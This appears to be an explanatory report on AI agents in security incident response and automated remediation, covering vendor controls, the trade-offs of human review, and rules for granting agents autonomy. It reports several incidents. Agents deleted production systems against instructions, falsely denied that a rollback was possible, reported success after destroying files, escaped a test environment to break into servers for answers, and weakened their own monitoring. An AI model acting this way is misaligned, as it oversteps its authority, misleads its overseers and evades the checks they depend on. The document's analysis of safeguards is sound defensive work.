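A playbook lists the steps to take in a particular kind of incident. People can follow it by hand, or software can carry out some of the steps. An automated playbook for malware might isolate the infected laptop, open a ticket and message the laptop's owner. Someone has chosen the trigger and the actions in advance, so an automated playbook resembles a standard change. An agent chooses its own steps during the incident, so whoever authorises it knows which tools it has but not how it will use them.

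Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security tools automate some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected machine to an isolated network. Companies have long isolated laptops automatically because the action is the same whatever the malware. Isolating a laptop inconveniences one person, leaves the disk intact and is quick to undo.

Rebuilding a server after an intrusion needs more judgement. The team must work out when the attacker got in, choose a backup from before that date, and check it for signs of tampering. It also has to restore dependent services in the right order and confirm with their owners that they work. Nelson and colleagues suggest removing some causes automatically, but make no such suggestion for recovery. They note that senior managers may keep for themselves the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service.

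Cloud systems routinely and automatically replace a crashed server if it holds no data of its own and they can create an identical one from a template. After an attack, though, the new server may have the same vulnerability, and replacing the old one may destroy the only evidence of what happened.

### How live response differs from patching

Leaving a patch in a queue for an hour doesn't make the code any worse, but an intruder can use that hour to get from a laptop to the file server. A developer can also test a patch on a copy of the program, whereas a responder often has to act on the live system.

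Repairs can destroy evidence too. The old code remains in the repository after a patch, but restarting a server erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of the attacker's program. Rebuilding the server erases the disk as well. Nelson and colleagues recommend preserving incident data and protecting the record of what responders did. Preserving the data can mean copying a server's memory before restarting it, which leaves the attacker connected for longer.

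Security teams sometimes delay containment to watch the attacker and learn more. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting lawyers first, because the attacker could break into other systems in the meantime. An agent scored on how quickly it resolves incidents would have little reason to wait or to save the evidence.

False alarms also do more harm in live systems, because acting on one can cause an outage, while a false finding in code wastes a developer's time. Attackers can trigger false alarms on purpose. If a playbook disables an account after ten failed sign-ins, anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out.

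### Disabling a suspected account

Suppose someone signs in to a finance manager's account at two in the morning with the correct password, from a country where the company has no office, and downloads 200 invoices. An agent can suspend the account immediately, or it can ask an analyst, who would need half an hour to investigate.

| | Agent suspends the account at once | Agent waits for the analyst |
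|---|---|---|
| An attacker has the password | The attacker loses the account within a minute or so | The attacker has another half hour to copy files or create another way in |
| The manager is travelling | The manager cannot run the payroll until somebody restores the account | The manager keeps working and the analyst dismisses the alert |

Even when an alarm is correct, suspending the account only contains the attack. The attacker may already have created a second account or an access key, so somebody still has to check for both.

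Whether to suspend at once depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the damage from the extra half hour of access would take staff 20 hours to put right, and a false lockout would take 2. If a share *p* of these alerts is true, immediate suspension saves staff time on average when 20*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when more than about 9 per cent of the alerts are true.

Now suppose the suspicious activity comes from the account that the upload service uses to store photographs. Suspending it would stop uploads for every customer. If a false alarm would waste 60 hours and the other figures stay the same, suspension is worthwhile only when more than 75 per cent of the alerts are true. If half are true, the agent should suspend the manager's account but ask before suspending the service's.

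A milder action can reduce the harm from a mistake. The agent could end the manager's current sessions and require a new sign-in with a code from the manager's phone. This would delay an innocent traveller by a minute, but it won't stop an attacker who has also taken over the phone. There should also be a way to restore the account that depends on neither the account nor the agent, because the manager may otherwise be unable to ask for help.

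### Agents in security operations

Figma, which makes design software, uses agents to investigate security alerts. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security*, the agents read audit logs from several cloud services, query more than 100 other sources and search past incidents. Engineers now resolve complex alerts about 70 per cent faster. The agents can also write code fixes, but their pull requests start as drafts, and people review the work.

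The system now pages on-call engineers 20 per cent less often because the agents lower the severity of some alerts. Lowering an alert's severity changes nothing in production, but if an agent wrongly does so for a real attack, the engineer may sleep through it. Decisions that keep alerts from reaching a person are therefore worth checking, even though they aren't repairs.

Figma built its system on Panther, a commercial product that collects and searches security logs and is now part of Databricks' Lakewatch. Panther requires human approval for every action that changes something, and it logs everything its AI does. Its agents can read and investigate without approval, but only with the permissions of the person who called them. This limit is weak when that person is a senior analyst who can disable any account in the company.

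The security team at Elastic, which sells search and security software, uses fixed queries to close obvious false alarms, then has agents investigate the rest. Elastic reports that an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now takes under three, and that the agents' verdicts are correct 92 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. It improved their accuracy by giving them more context, including the reasons analysts had given for closing similar alerts in the previous 30 days, without changing models.

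An overall accuracy of 92 per cent doesn't show how many attacks the agents miss. If 10 alerts in 1,000 are real, an agent that dismisses all 1,000 is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every attack. Learning from past closures could also spread mistakes. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert as harmless, the agent may recommend the same verdict next time, and analysts may not notice because they now clear most alerts with one click.

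TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, goes further by having a single agent triage problems, fix them and approve changes. The agent can approve only well-understood, low-risk patterns, and everything else goes to people, according to the company's *Scaling security in the age of AI, part 2*. The agent may therefore judge its own earlier work, so safety depends heavily on who decides which patterns are low-risk.

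### Agents that keep services running

Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping online services running. The large cloud providers now sell agents for this work, and their documentation describes different limits on what the agents can do.

| Agent | Without approval | Only with approval | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent in Review mode | Reading the state of systems, sending emails and messages | Changes to cloud resources | Deletions and commands to the store of passwords and keys |
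| The same agent in Autonomous mode | Any other change its permissions allow, such as a restart | Actions that need a person's extra permissions | The same commands |
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigating | Any supported change | Deletions, and some changes to what other accounts may do |

Microsoft's agent can only read until a customer grants it permission to make changes. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed cloud resources without human approval. Microsoft's *Run modes* now gives Review as the general default but Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular incidents. The same page recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. A customer who grants write permissions and accepts the default plan settings therefore gets less oversight than Microsoft recommends.

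Microsoft suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks and then letting it act alone in situations where people consistently approve its proposals. But consistent approval is weak evidence that the proposals are safe, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

Administrators can also write small programs, called hooks, that check the agent's actions. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, a hook that permits an action overrides even a rule that forbids it everywhere, although the system logs each override. The ability to create hooks therefore needs as much protection as the rules do.

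An example in Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* shows the difference between restoring a service and repairing it. An alert goes off because a service is using too much memory. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours, that nobody has deployed new code recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem before. A person approves another restart. Memory use falls from 94 to 42 per cent, and the agent declares the incident resolved.

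A restart frees memory almost regardless of what filled it, so the agent's check would probably have passed even if the cause remained. If somebody had been sending two-gigabyte photographs to the upload service, the restart would have erased some of the evidence and the memory would soon have filled again. Restarting is reasonable containment at that hour, but the second incident should also produce a finding that stays open until somebody explains it. Otherwise, the agent's record of another successful restart makes it more likely to restart the service a third time.

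AWS's Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) investigates by itself and proposes a change with steps for undoing it, but AWS does not make the change until a person approves it. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) explains that the customer gives the agent a role that limits what it can ever do. After each approval, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation. The agent will not delete anything, even if the role allows it and a person has approved.

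Takayama tested this by breaking two network connections. The agent restored one by adding a missing route. It diagnosed the other correctly but could not repair it, because the necessary change to a firewall rule was not on AWS's list of supported actions. This restriction meant a person had to make a harmless repair by hand.

Tying credentials to one operation also helps when an approval prompt is misleading. InfoQ describes research by the security firm Wiz in which malicious code repositories tricked six AI coding assistants into showing users a harmless-looking approval prompt. If the prompt and the credentials come from the same request, an agent can't use approval for a restart to do something else.

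AWS has also published a design that connects the investigating agent to Kiro, AWS's coding agent. Kiro turns the investigating agent's plan into a code change and opens a pull request. The only human step is approving that request, which deploys the change, so whoever approves the code also decides when it goes live.

Resolve AI, a smaller company, also requires approval for every action. Its *Mitigation Actions* rates silencing an alert as low risk because a person can reverse it at any time. Silencing does no direct damage, but anyone who silences the memory alert may not learn about the next attack until the service stops.

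### SHIELDS

Some agents repair weaknesses in live machines before anyone attacks them. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hardens Linux computers by changing their settings to leave attackers fewer openings. The OpenSCAP scanner compares each machine with security rules from the US Department of Defense. Existing tools can apply ready-made fixes but do not adapt when a fix fails.

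SHIELDS divides the work among four agents. Before any of them acts, an ordinary program removes findings about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or leave the machine unable to start. No instruction to the model can change that exclusion. A Triage Agent then sorts the remaining findings into those that are safe to repair, those that need a person, and those that are too dangerous.

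A Remedy Agent plans each repair. A Review Agent judges whether the plan would work, and a QA Agent looks for harm it could do to the rest of the system. If both approve, the Remedy Agent makes the change and OpenSCAP checks the rule again. If either agent rejects the plan or the check fails, the Remedy Agent tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

The researchers tried six models on three test machines. The best result came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which fixed 110 of 150 findings (73 per cent) on the largest machine. It fixed 53 per cent on the medium machine and 31 per cent on the small one. Hamara and colleagues think the larger machines had more of the easy, mechanical faults. The largest machine began with about 250 findings, so the model could have fixed as few as 44 per cent of them.

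One strength of the final scan is that neither the Remedy Agent nor its reviewers wrote it. But it only tests whether a setting matches the rule, so it can miss a change that breaks a program relying on the old setting. The test machines were also clean copies with no customers depending on them. The researchers plan to add reviewers that consider which software the machine is meant to run, and a formal way to undo changes.

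The review stage has two weaknesses. All four agents use the same model in each test, so they may share blind spots. The Remedy Agent is also instructed to proceed with its best plan if the reviewers reject three versions. If it follows that instruction, reviewers can delay a harmful change but can't prevent it. It would be safer to leave the finding open after the third rejection and send it to a person, as the Triage Agent can already do.

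### When the repair causes the outage

Automated updates caused large-scale damage before AI agents were common. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new rules for detecting attacks. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The rules used 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's validator, the program that checked such files before release, passed the file because it was also written for 21 values.

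The validator thus contained the same mistake it was supposed to catch, much like tests that an agent writes for its own patch. CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone at once, although releasing it to a small group first would have exposed the problem. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

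In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an AI programming tools company, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*.

Vanlightly compares this with an accident involving Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that a user had asked to move some files. Its command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to the folder that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then looked in the old folder, found it empty and reported success. A successful move would also have emptied the old folder, so the agent could only have found the error by checking the new one.

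Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage, because the false belief behind the mistake also affects the agent's attempt to repair it. A person could undo the damage without relying on the agent's account if there were backups that the agent could only read and a log written before each action. In Lemkin's case, the rollback worked regardless of the agent's assessment of it.

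The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* describes an AWS outage in December 2025, relaying a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes to the system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

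Reuters reports that Amazon confirmed the outage, but Amazon disputes the cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

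These explanations are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a destructive repair and the access controls may have allowed it. Amazon responded to the access problem with new safeguards, which it says include mandatory peer review for access to production. AWS also later built Ops Agent to refuse deletions, which would have blocked this kind of repair too.

Keeping an agent from making changes does not prevent every outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, March 2026) reported four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. Roytburg links the site's failures to inaccurate advice that an agent took from an old internal wiki. An engineer who acts on such advice can cause the same outage as an agent with permission to act, so the advice needs checking against the live system before anyone follows it.

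## Which fixes an agent may make alone

Requiring a person to approve every change slows an agent down and still lets some mistakes through, so a company has to decide which fixes should wait for approval. It can divide the last five of the eight steps, from drafting to closure, in five main ways.

| Arrangement | Drafts | Verifies | Approves | Deploys | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | Agent | Same agent | Same agent | Same agent | Same agent |
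| Agent drafts, human merges | Agent | Same agent | A person | The usual release system | A person |
| Separate verifier, then human | Agent | Another agent or tool | A person | The usual release system | The verifier |
| Pre-approved classes | Agent | Checks that the agent can't edit | A person, once for the whole class | The release system, automatically | A fresh scan |
| Fix first, review later | Agent | Same agent, then an independent reviewer | Nobody until the review | Same agent | The reviewer |

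Suppose the agent has written the narrow patch for the upload service. An agent working alone would deploy it and close the finding. A person who had to merge it might remember the phone app, and a separate verifier might try a request with a false length. The patch would qualify for automatic deployment only if somebody had approved a class of fixes as broad as "security patches written by our agent". If the agent deployed the patch before review, customers with the phone app couldn't upload anything until the reviewer noticed the problem.

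### Who favours what

Even companies that sell autonomous remediation rarely recommend letting one agent handle everything from detection to repair on important systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a product from Cogent that lets customers decide how much its agents may do. They can require human approval for every change to critical production systems and for none in "lower environments", such as the copies developers use for testing. Cogent treats a fix as incomplete until an independent check confirms it. Seal Security (2026) announced a "fully autonomous" agent that leaves final approval to a person.

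Cogent argues that the agents save time. If a software maker publishes a warning at two in the morning, the agents can find the affected machines and start repairs before the security team's first meeting. The company says large customers have cut their average time to repair critical vulnerabilities by 97 per cent. But that average would include any wrong fixes that the independent check missed.

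In many products, an agent drafts the fix and a person merges it. Google Cloud describes CodeMender this way. Xint, which sells AI bug discovery, wants an engineer to approve every patch. It argues in Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?* that unsupervised agents have already caused outages and that a local patch in a complex company can break something elsewhere. Xint's main product finds bugs, so it has little to lose if customers distrust automatic fixing.

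The security company Snyk, which sells separate validation, argues for it in *The Generator Can't Be the Validator* (2026), a response to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Snyk objects that OpenAI had built the models, run the test and guarded the environment, with no outsider watching.

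The incident is good evidence for imposing limits that a model can't remove, but it involved no patches, so it is weak evidence about whether an author can judge its own fix. Snyk tested something closer to that question by running 300 AI security scans on identical code with identical prompts. About 85 per cent of the findings that matched known vulnerabilities came back in every run, but nearly half of the other findings appeared in only one run out of five. Snyk concludes that validation needs a tool that gives the same answer each time. But such a tool can still be wrong, and CrowdStrike's validator would presumably have passed the faulty file every time.

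Other sellers divide the work differently. Pixee's *How to validate AI-generated security fixes before merging* recommends that one agent write the fix, seeing only security-relevant context, that an independent agent score it, and that the customer's usual merge rules then apply. According to TechIntelPro's *novee launches agentic fix for ai pen testing platform*, Novee, which sells automated attack testing, passes its finding to a coding agent the customer chooses, then retests the system itself, so the fixer doesn't control the final test. But if Novee only repeats the original attack, a patch that blocks just that route will pass.

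OpenSSF (2026) gives the strictest general advice. It calls for automated tests and human peer review before anyone merges an AI patch, human approval for risky actions, and a kill switch. It also recommends separating finding from validating, because an agent that attempts both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Separation also helps with the opposite mistake, which Cloudflare feared, of an agent confirming everything it finds.

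Patches for easy faults may not all need human review. Wheeler points out in OpenSSF's guide that many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing only one line or a few adjacent lines, and that AI can be especially good at such changes once it knows what to fix.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude from their 1Password study that highly automated pipelines are currently more likely to alter an application, add vulnerabilities or hide old ones than to fix known ones. Their conclusion rests on the disputed 26 per cent success rate for six hard faults, so it may not hold for easy ones. 1Password reports that an average attempt, including the agent's own validation, cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Those sums exclude the cost of confirming that the patch was right, which now accounts for most of the expense.

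Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running code and to keep domain experts as final reviewers "at current model capabilities". That wording allows for less human review as models improve. Anthropic's Claude Code team already lets some low-risk changes through without a person's approval.

Cogent and OpenSSF would both have a person approve changes to critical production systems. They differ over other changes. Whether those need approval depends on how much damage review prevents and how much harm the delay causes.

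### When review is worth the delay

Independent review makes a bad fix less likely but leaves the fault open longer. Let *q1* be the chance that a fix is bad without review, *q2* the chance that it is bad with review, and *D* the damage a bad fix does. Let *h* be the daily chance of an attack through the fault, *d* the number of days that review delays the fix, and *L* the loss from an attack.

Releasing the fix at once costs *q1* × *D* on average. Reviewing it first costs *q2* × *D*, plus *h* × *d* × *L* for the extra days of exposure. Review therefore pays when:

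(*q1* − *q2*) × *D* > *h* × *d* × *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that the daily chance of attack is 1 per cent, review takes three days and an attack would cost $1 million. The delay then costs $30,000 on average. If review cuts the chance of a bad fix from 10 to 3 per cent, it is worth the delay when *D*, the cost of a bad fix, exceeds about $430,000.

*D* includes the cost of a fault that stays open after somebody has marked it closed, which depends on how long the mistake stays hidden. If an attack is as likely on each day the mistake stays hidden as on each day of the review, *h* and *L* affect both sides of the comparison and almost cancel out when *h* is small. A three-day review that cuts the chance of a bad fix by seven percentage points is then worthwhile if the mistake would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 43 days (3 divided by 0.07). With *h* at 1 per cent, the threshold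 is about 55 days.

Temporary containment lowers *h*. If a gateway rule cuts the daily chance of attack from 1 to 0.2 per cent, the delay costs $6,000, and review is worthwhile once *D* exceeds about $86,000. The formula leaves out the reviewer's wages, which are small compared with a $30,000 delay but can determine whether review is worthwhile when an attack is very unlikely.

System administrators faced a similar choice long before AI agents. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) recommends installing a patch once the expected cost of installing it is no higher than the expected cost of a breach. The first is the cost of the work plus the chance of a bad patch multiplied by the cost of recovering from it. The second is the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost.

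Beattie and colleagues examined 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that the makers had revised or withdrawn 20 of them. Half of those problems took more than 17 days to discover. They suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before installing a patch, so that other users would find the bad ones first. But a company repairing its own code has no other users to test the patch first, and attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch exists.

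*h* is the hardest quantity to estimate. Beattie and colleagues left it to each administrator, since a private server behind a firewall attracts fewer attacks than a controversial public website. A single figure for *D* also combines different kinds of harm. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled patch timing as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability, which a company may value differently.

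### Three kinds of fix

The table keeps the $30,000 cost of delay and changes the other figures. The 20 per cent for memory-safety fixes is roughly what Team Atlanta found for the best agents, and the rest are guesses.

| | Routine library update | Memory-safety fix in C | Change to access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad fix without review | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a bad fix with review | 1.5% | 8% | 5% |
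| Damage from a bad fix | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Average damage that review prevents | $250 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Review pays once damage exceeds | $6 million | $250,000 | $200,000 |

A library update that fixes a known vulnerability is well suited to automatic deployment. Few reviewers will read all of another company's code, so review catches few mistakes, and the company can usually return to the old version if something breaks. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that trusts its tests and vulnerability scanner enough to let an agent make such updates alone. The same team requires an approved plan and step-by-step review for any change to the code that checks users' identities.

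Delaying an update that fixes no vulnerability adds almost no security risk. A pause of a few days may even help, because other users might discover a malicious version before the company installs it. Snyk mentions a hijacked maintainer account that spread a remote-access trojan through one of the most-downloaded JavaScript packages.

On these figures, the memory-safety fix is worth reviewing, and machines can do much of the review. A separate verifier can fuzz the patched program overnight with inputs that the fixer hasn't seen. If that shortened the whole review from three days to six hours with the same accuracy, the delay would cost $2,500 and review would be worthwhile once *D* exceeded about $21,000. A person should still check where the patch makes its change. Even a small patch can be unsafe, as with the wrong mruby patch, which only added a guard near the crash.

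Access rules are harder because the code doesn't fully record who should be allowed to do what. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, defines the easy bugs as those that don't require knowing this. Suppose an agent finds that warehouse staff can open customers' invoices. This may be a fault, or the staff may need the invoices to check deliveries. A second AI reviewer wouldn't know either, so somebody responsible for the invoices has to decide. More of these findings may soon reach repair agents. SiliconANGLE's *Harness launches AI agents that triage and patch vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harness's scanner now looks for missing authorisation checks, which conventional tools tend not to detect.

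Mistakes that give people too much access can also stay hidden for a long time, because the people who gain it may never mention it. People who lose access usually complain the same day. A company could therefore let an agent narrow access temporarily but require a person's approval to widen it. The permission to narrow access needs exceptions where a lockout would be dangerous, such as for a nurse who needs patient records.

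### An attack with no reviewer available

Suppose attackers start crashing the upload service at three in the morning, and nobody qualified to review a patch will be available for six hours. Because the attack is already happening, the cost of delay is the damage over those hours, say $200,000. If review would cut the chance of a bad fix by seven percentage points, waiting is worthwhile only if a bad fix would cause more than about $2.9 million in damage.

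The agent should then act, but it could start by switching off uploads until the morning instead of applying the patch. If that stops the crashes and costs $20,000 in lost business, waiting for review is worthwhile once *D* exceeds about $290,000. The company can decide in advance which services the agent may switch off and for how long.

If no containment measure works, the agent can fix the fault first and have the fix reviewed later. As with other emergency changes, the agent shouldn't declare the emergency itself. It should save the evidence and try the patch on one server before the others. The finding should stay open until an independent reviewer has tested the fix. The review needs a deadline and a named person, or it may never happen.

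Meta already lets some human-written changes go live before a person reviews them, but it selects them for low predicted risk rather than urgency. By default, only the 5 per cent of changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). A patch written during an attack is unlikely to be among them, so Meta's experience is of little use in judging how safe an emergency fix would be.

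### An agent that repairs its own monitoring

A repair agent's command log may stop because its disk is full. With the necessary access, the agent could delete old entries or record fewer commands. Either change would pass a test that checks only whether the log works again. But deleting entries could destroy evidence of an earlier mistake, and recording fewer commands could hide a later one.

*D* has no obvious upper limit here, because one bad fix can hide many others. The company also can't estimate *q1* reliably if its measurements come from the same monitoring. The harm from delay is easier to control, since the company can stop the agent until the log works. Independent review is therefore almost always worth it. If the agent also protects live systems, a person or a separately monitored agent will have to take over that work in the meantime.

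An agent that finds a fault in its own logging may report it and suggest a repair. A person should make the repair from an account that the agent can't use, then run a harmless command and check that it appears in the log. OpenAI's two cases of agents that weakened their monitoring began with routine instructions, so these steps should be followed even when the agent's task looks routine.

Meta applies a similar restriction to its coding agent, which works from "runbooks", prewritten instructions for one type of change. Its automatic merging system excludes runbooks whose names contain certain words, such as "test", so that the agent doesn't change test infrastructure without human oversight. Protecting the test files themselves is safer than checking names, because a runbook called "tidy build files" could also weaken a test.

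### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Greater capability alone doesn't justify giving an agent more permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases how much autonomy an agent is allowed on how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept. It sets out five levels of autonomy and predicts that most applications will stay at the lower three, where people start, instruct or supervise the agent.

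Meta has the most extensive record of automatic approval. Its RADAR system has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Each runbook may merge changes without human review only if, over the previous 60 days, it had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. A model also predicts the risk of each change. Most runbooks may merge only changes it ranks among the safest 20 per cent, while those with a strong record may merge changes among the safest 50 per cent.

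Daily limits keep one runbook from flooding the system, and people have time to reject an approved change before it merges. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents and keeps code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act out of the system.

Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of this gap must come from RADAR picking the changes least likely to go wrong. In a more informative footnote, they report that experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If the experts were right, *q1* and *q2* were nearly equal for the mistakes that caused incidents, and human review would have prevented little of that damage.

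Meta also raised RADAR's general risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent without a reported loss of safety, though other rules may have changed too. The agent's typical jobs include removing unused code and fixing style warnings, so these results don't show that it could safely repair vulnerabilities alone. Revert and incident counts, like change fail rates, don't capture incomplete security fixes.

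A short run of correct fixes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets 14 per cent of its fixes wrong has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 20 in a row right. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent, a company needs about 150 correct fixes in a row. Those fixes should all be of the same kind, since a good record on library updates is poor evidence of how well the agent fixes access rules.

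*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for moving an agent between levels of autonomy, one skill at a time. To be promoted, the agent must need fewer corrections than it did three assessment periods earlier, and the share of its work that people correct must be below a set limit. It must also pass a quality score, if one exists, and a person must authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections rise too far. Taken literally, the formula would never promote an agent that had needed no corrections from the start, because its corrections could not fall below zero. The paper's small trial, in which one model scored another's answers, did not test the promotion rules.

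They also warn that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and recommend seeded checks. A company could plant the narrow patch among real ones and see who catches it. If reviewers catch only half of the planted mistakes, a recorded error rate of 2 per cent suggests a true rate of about 4 per cent.

An agent that fixes faults should not supply the results used to decide which fixes it may make alone. The PatchBench results showed that an agent looks much safer than it is when it is judged only by whether the original crash stops. An agent could also improve its record by choosing easy faults or by making repairs without reporting them. Someone else should pick closed findings at random, try to break the repaired code with new tests, and count how many faults remain.

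*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares this process to giving a new employee more responsibility after sustained good work. It rejects trust that the agent controls, and lets evidence unlock only authority that the organisation has already declared. A good record at patching could therefore never give an agent the power to change its own monitoring unless the organisation had declared that power in advance.

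Results can also go out of date. *Soei* (2026) proposes that an agent lose autonomy automatically when repeat tests or production evidence cross a limit, for example after a model upgrade. Companies now change models often enough that a record of 150 good fixes may come from a model they no longer use. Before giving the new model the same permissions, a company can test it on past faults with known correct fixes. Some of those faults should be private, because the model may have seen public fixes in training.
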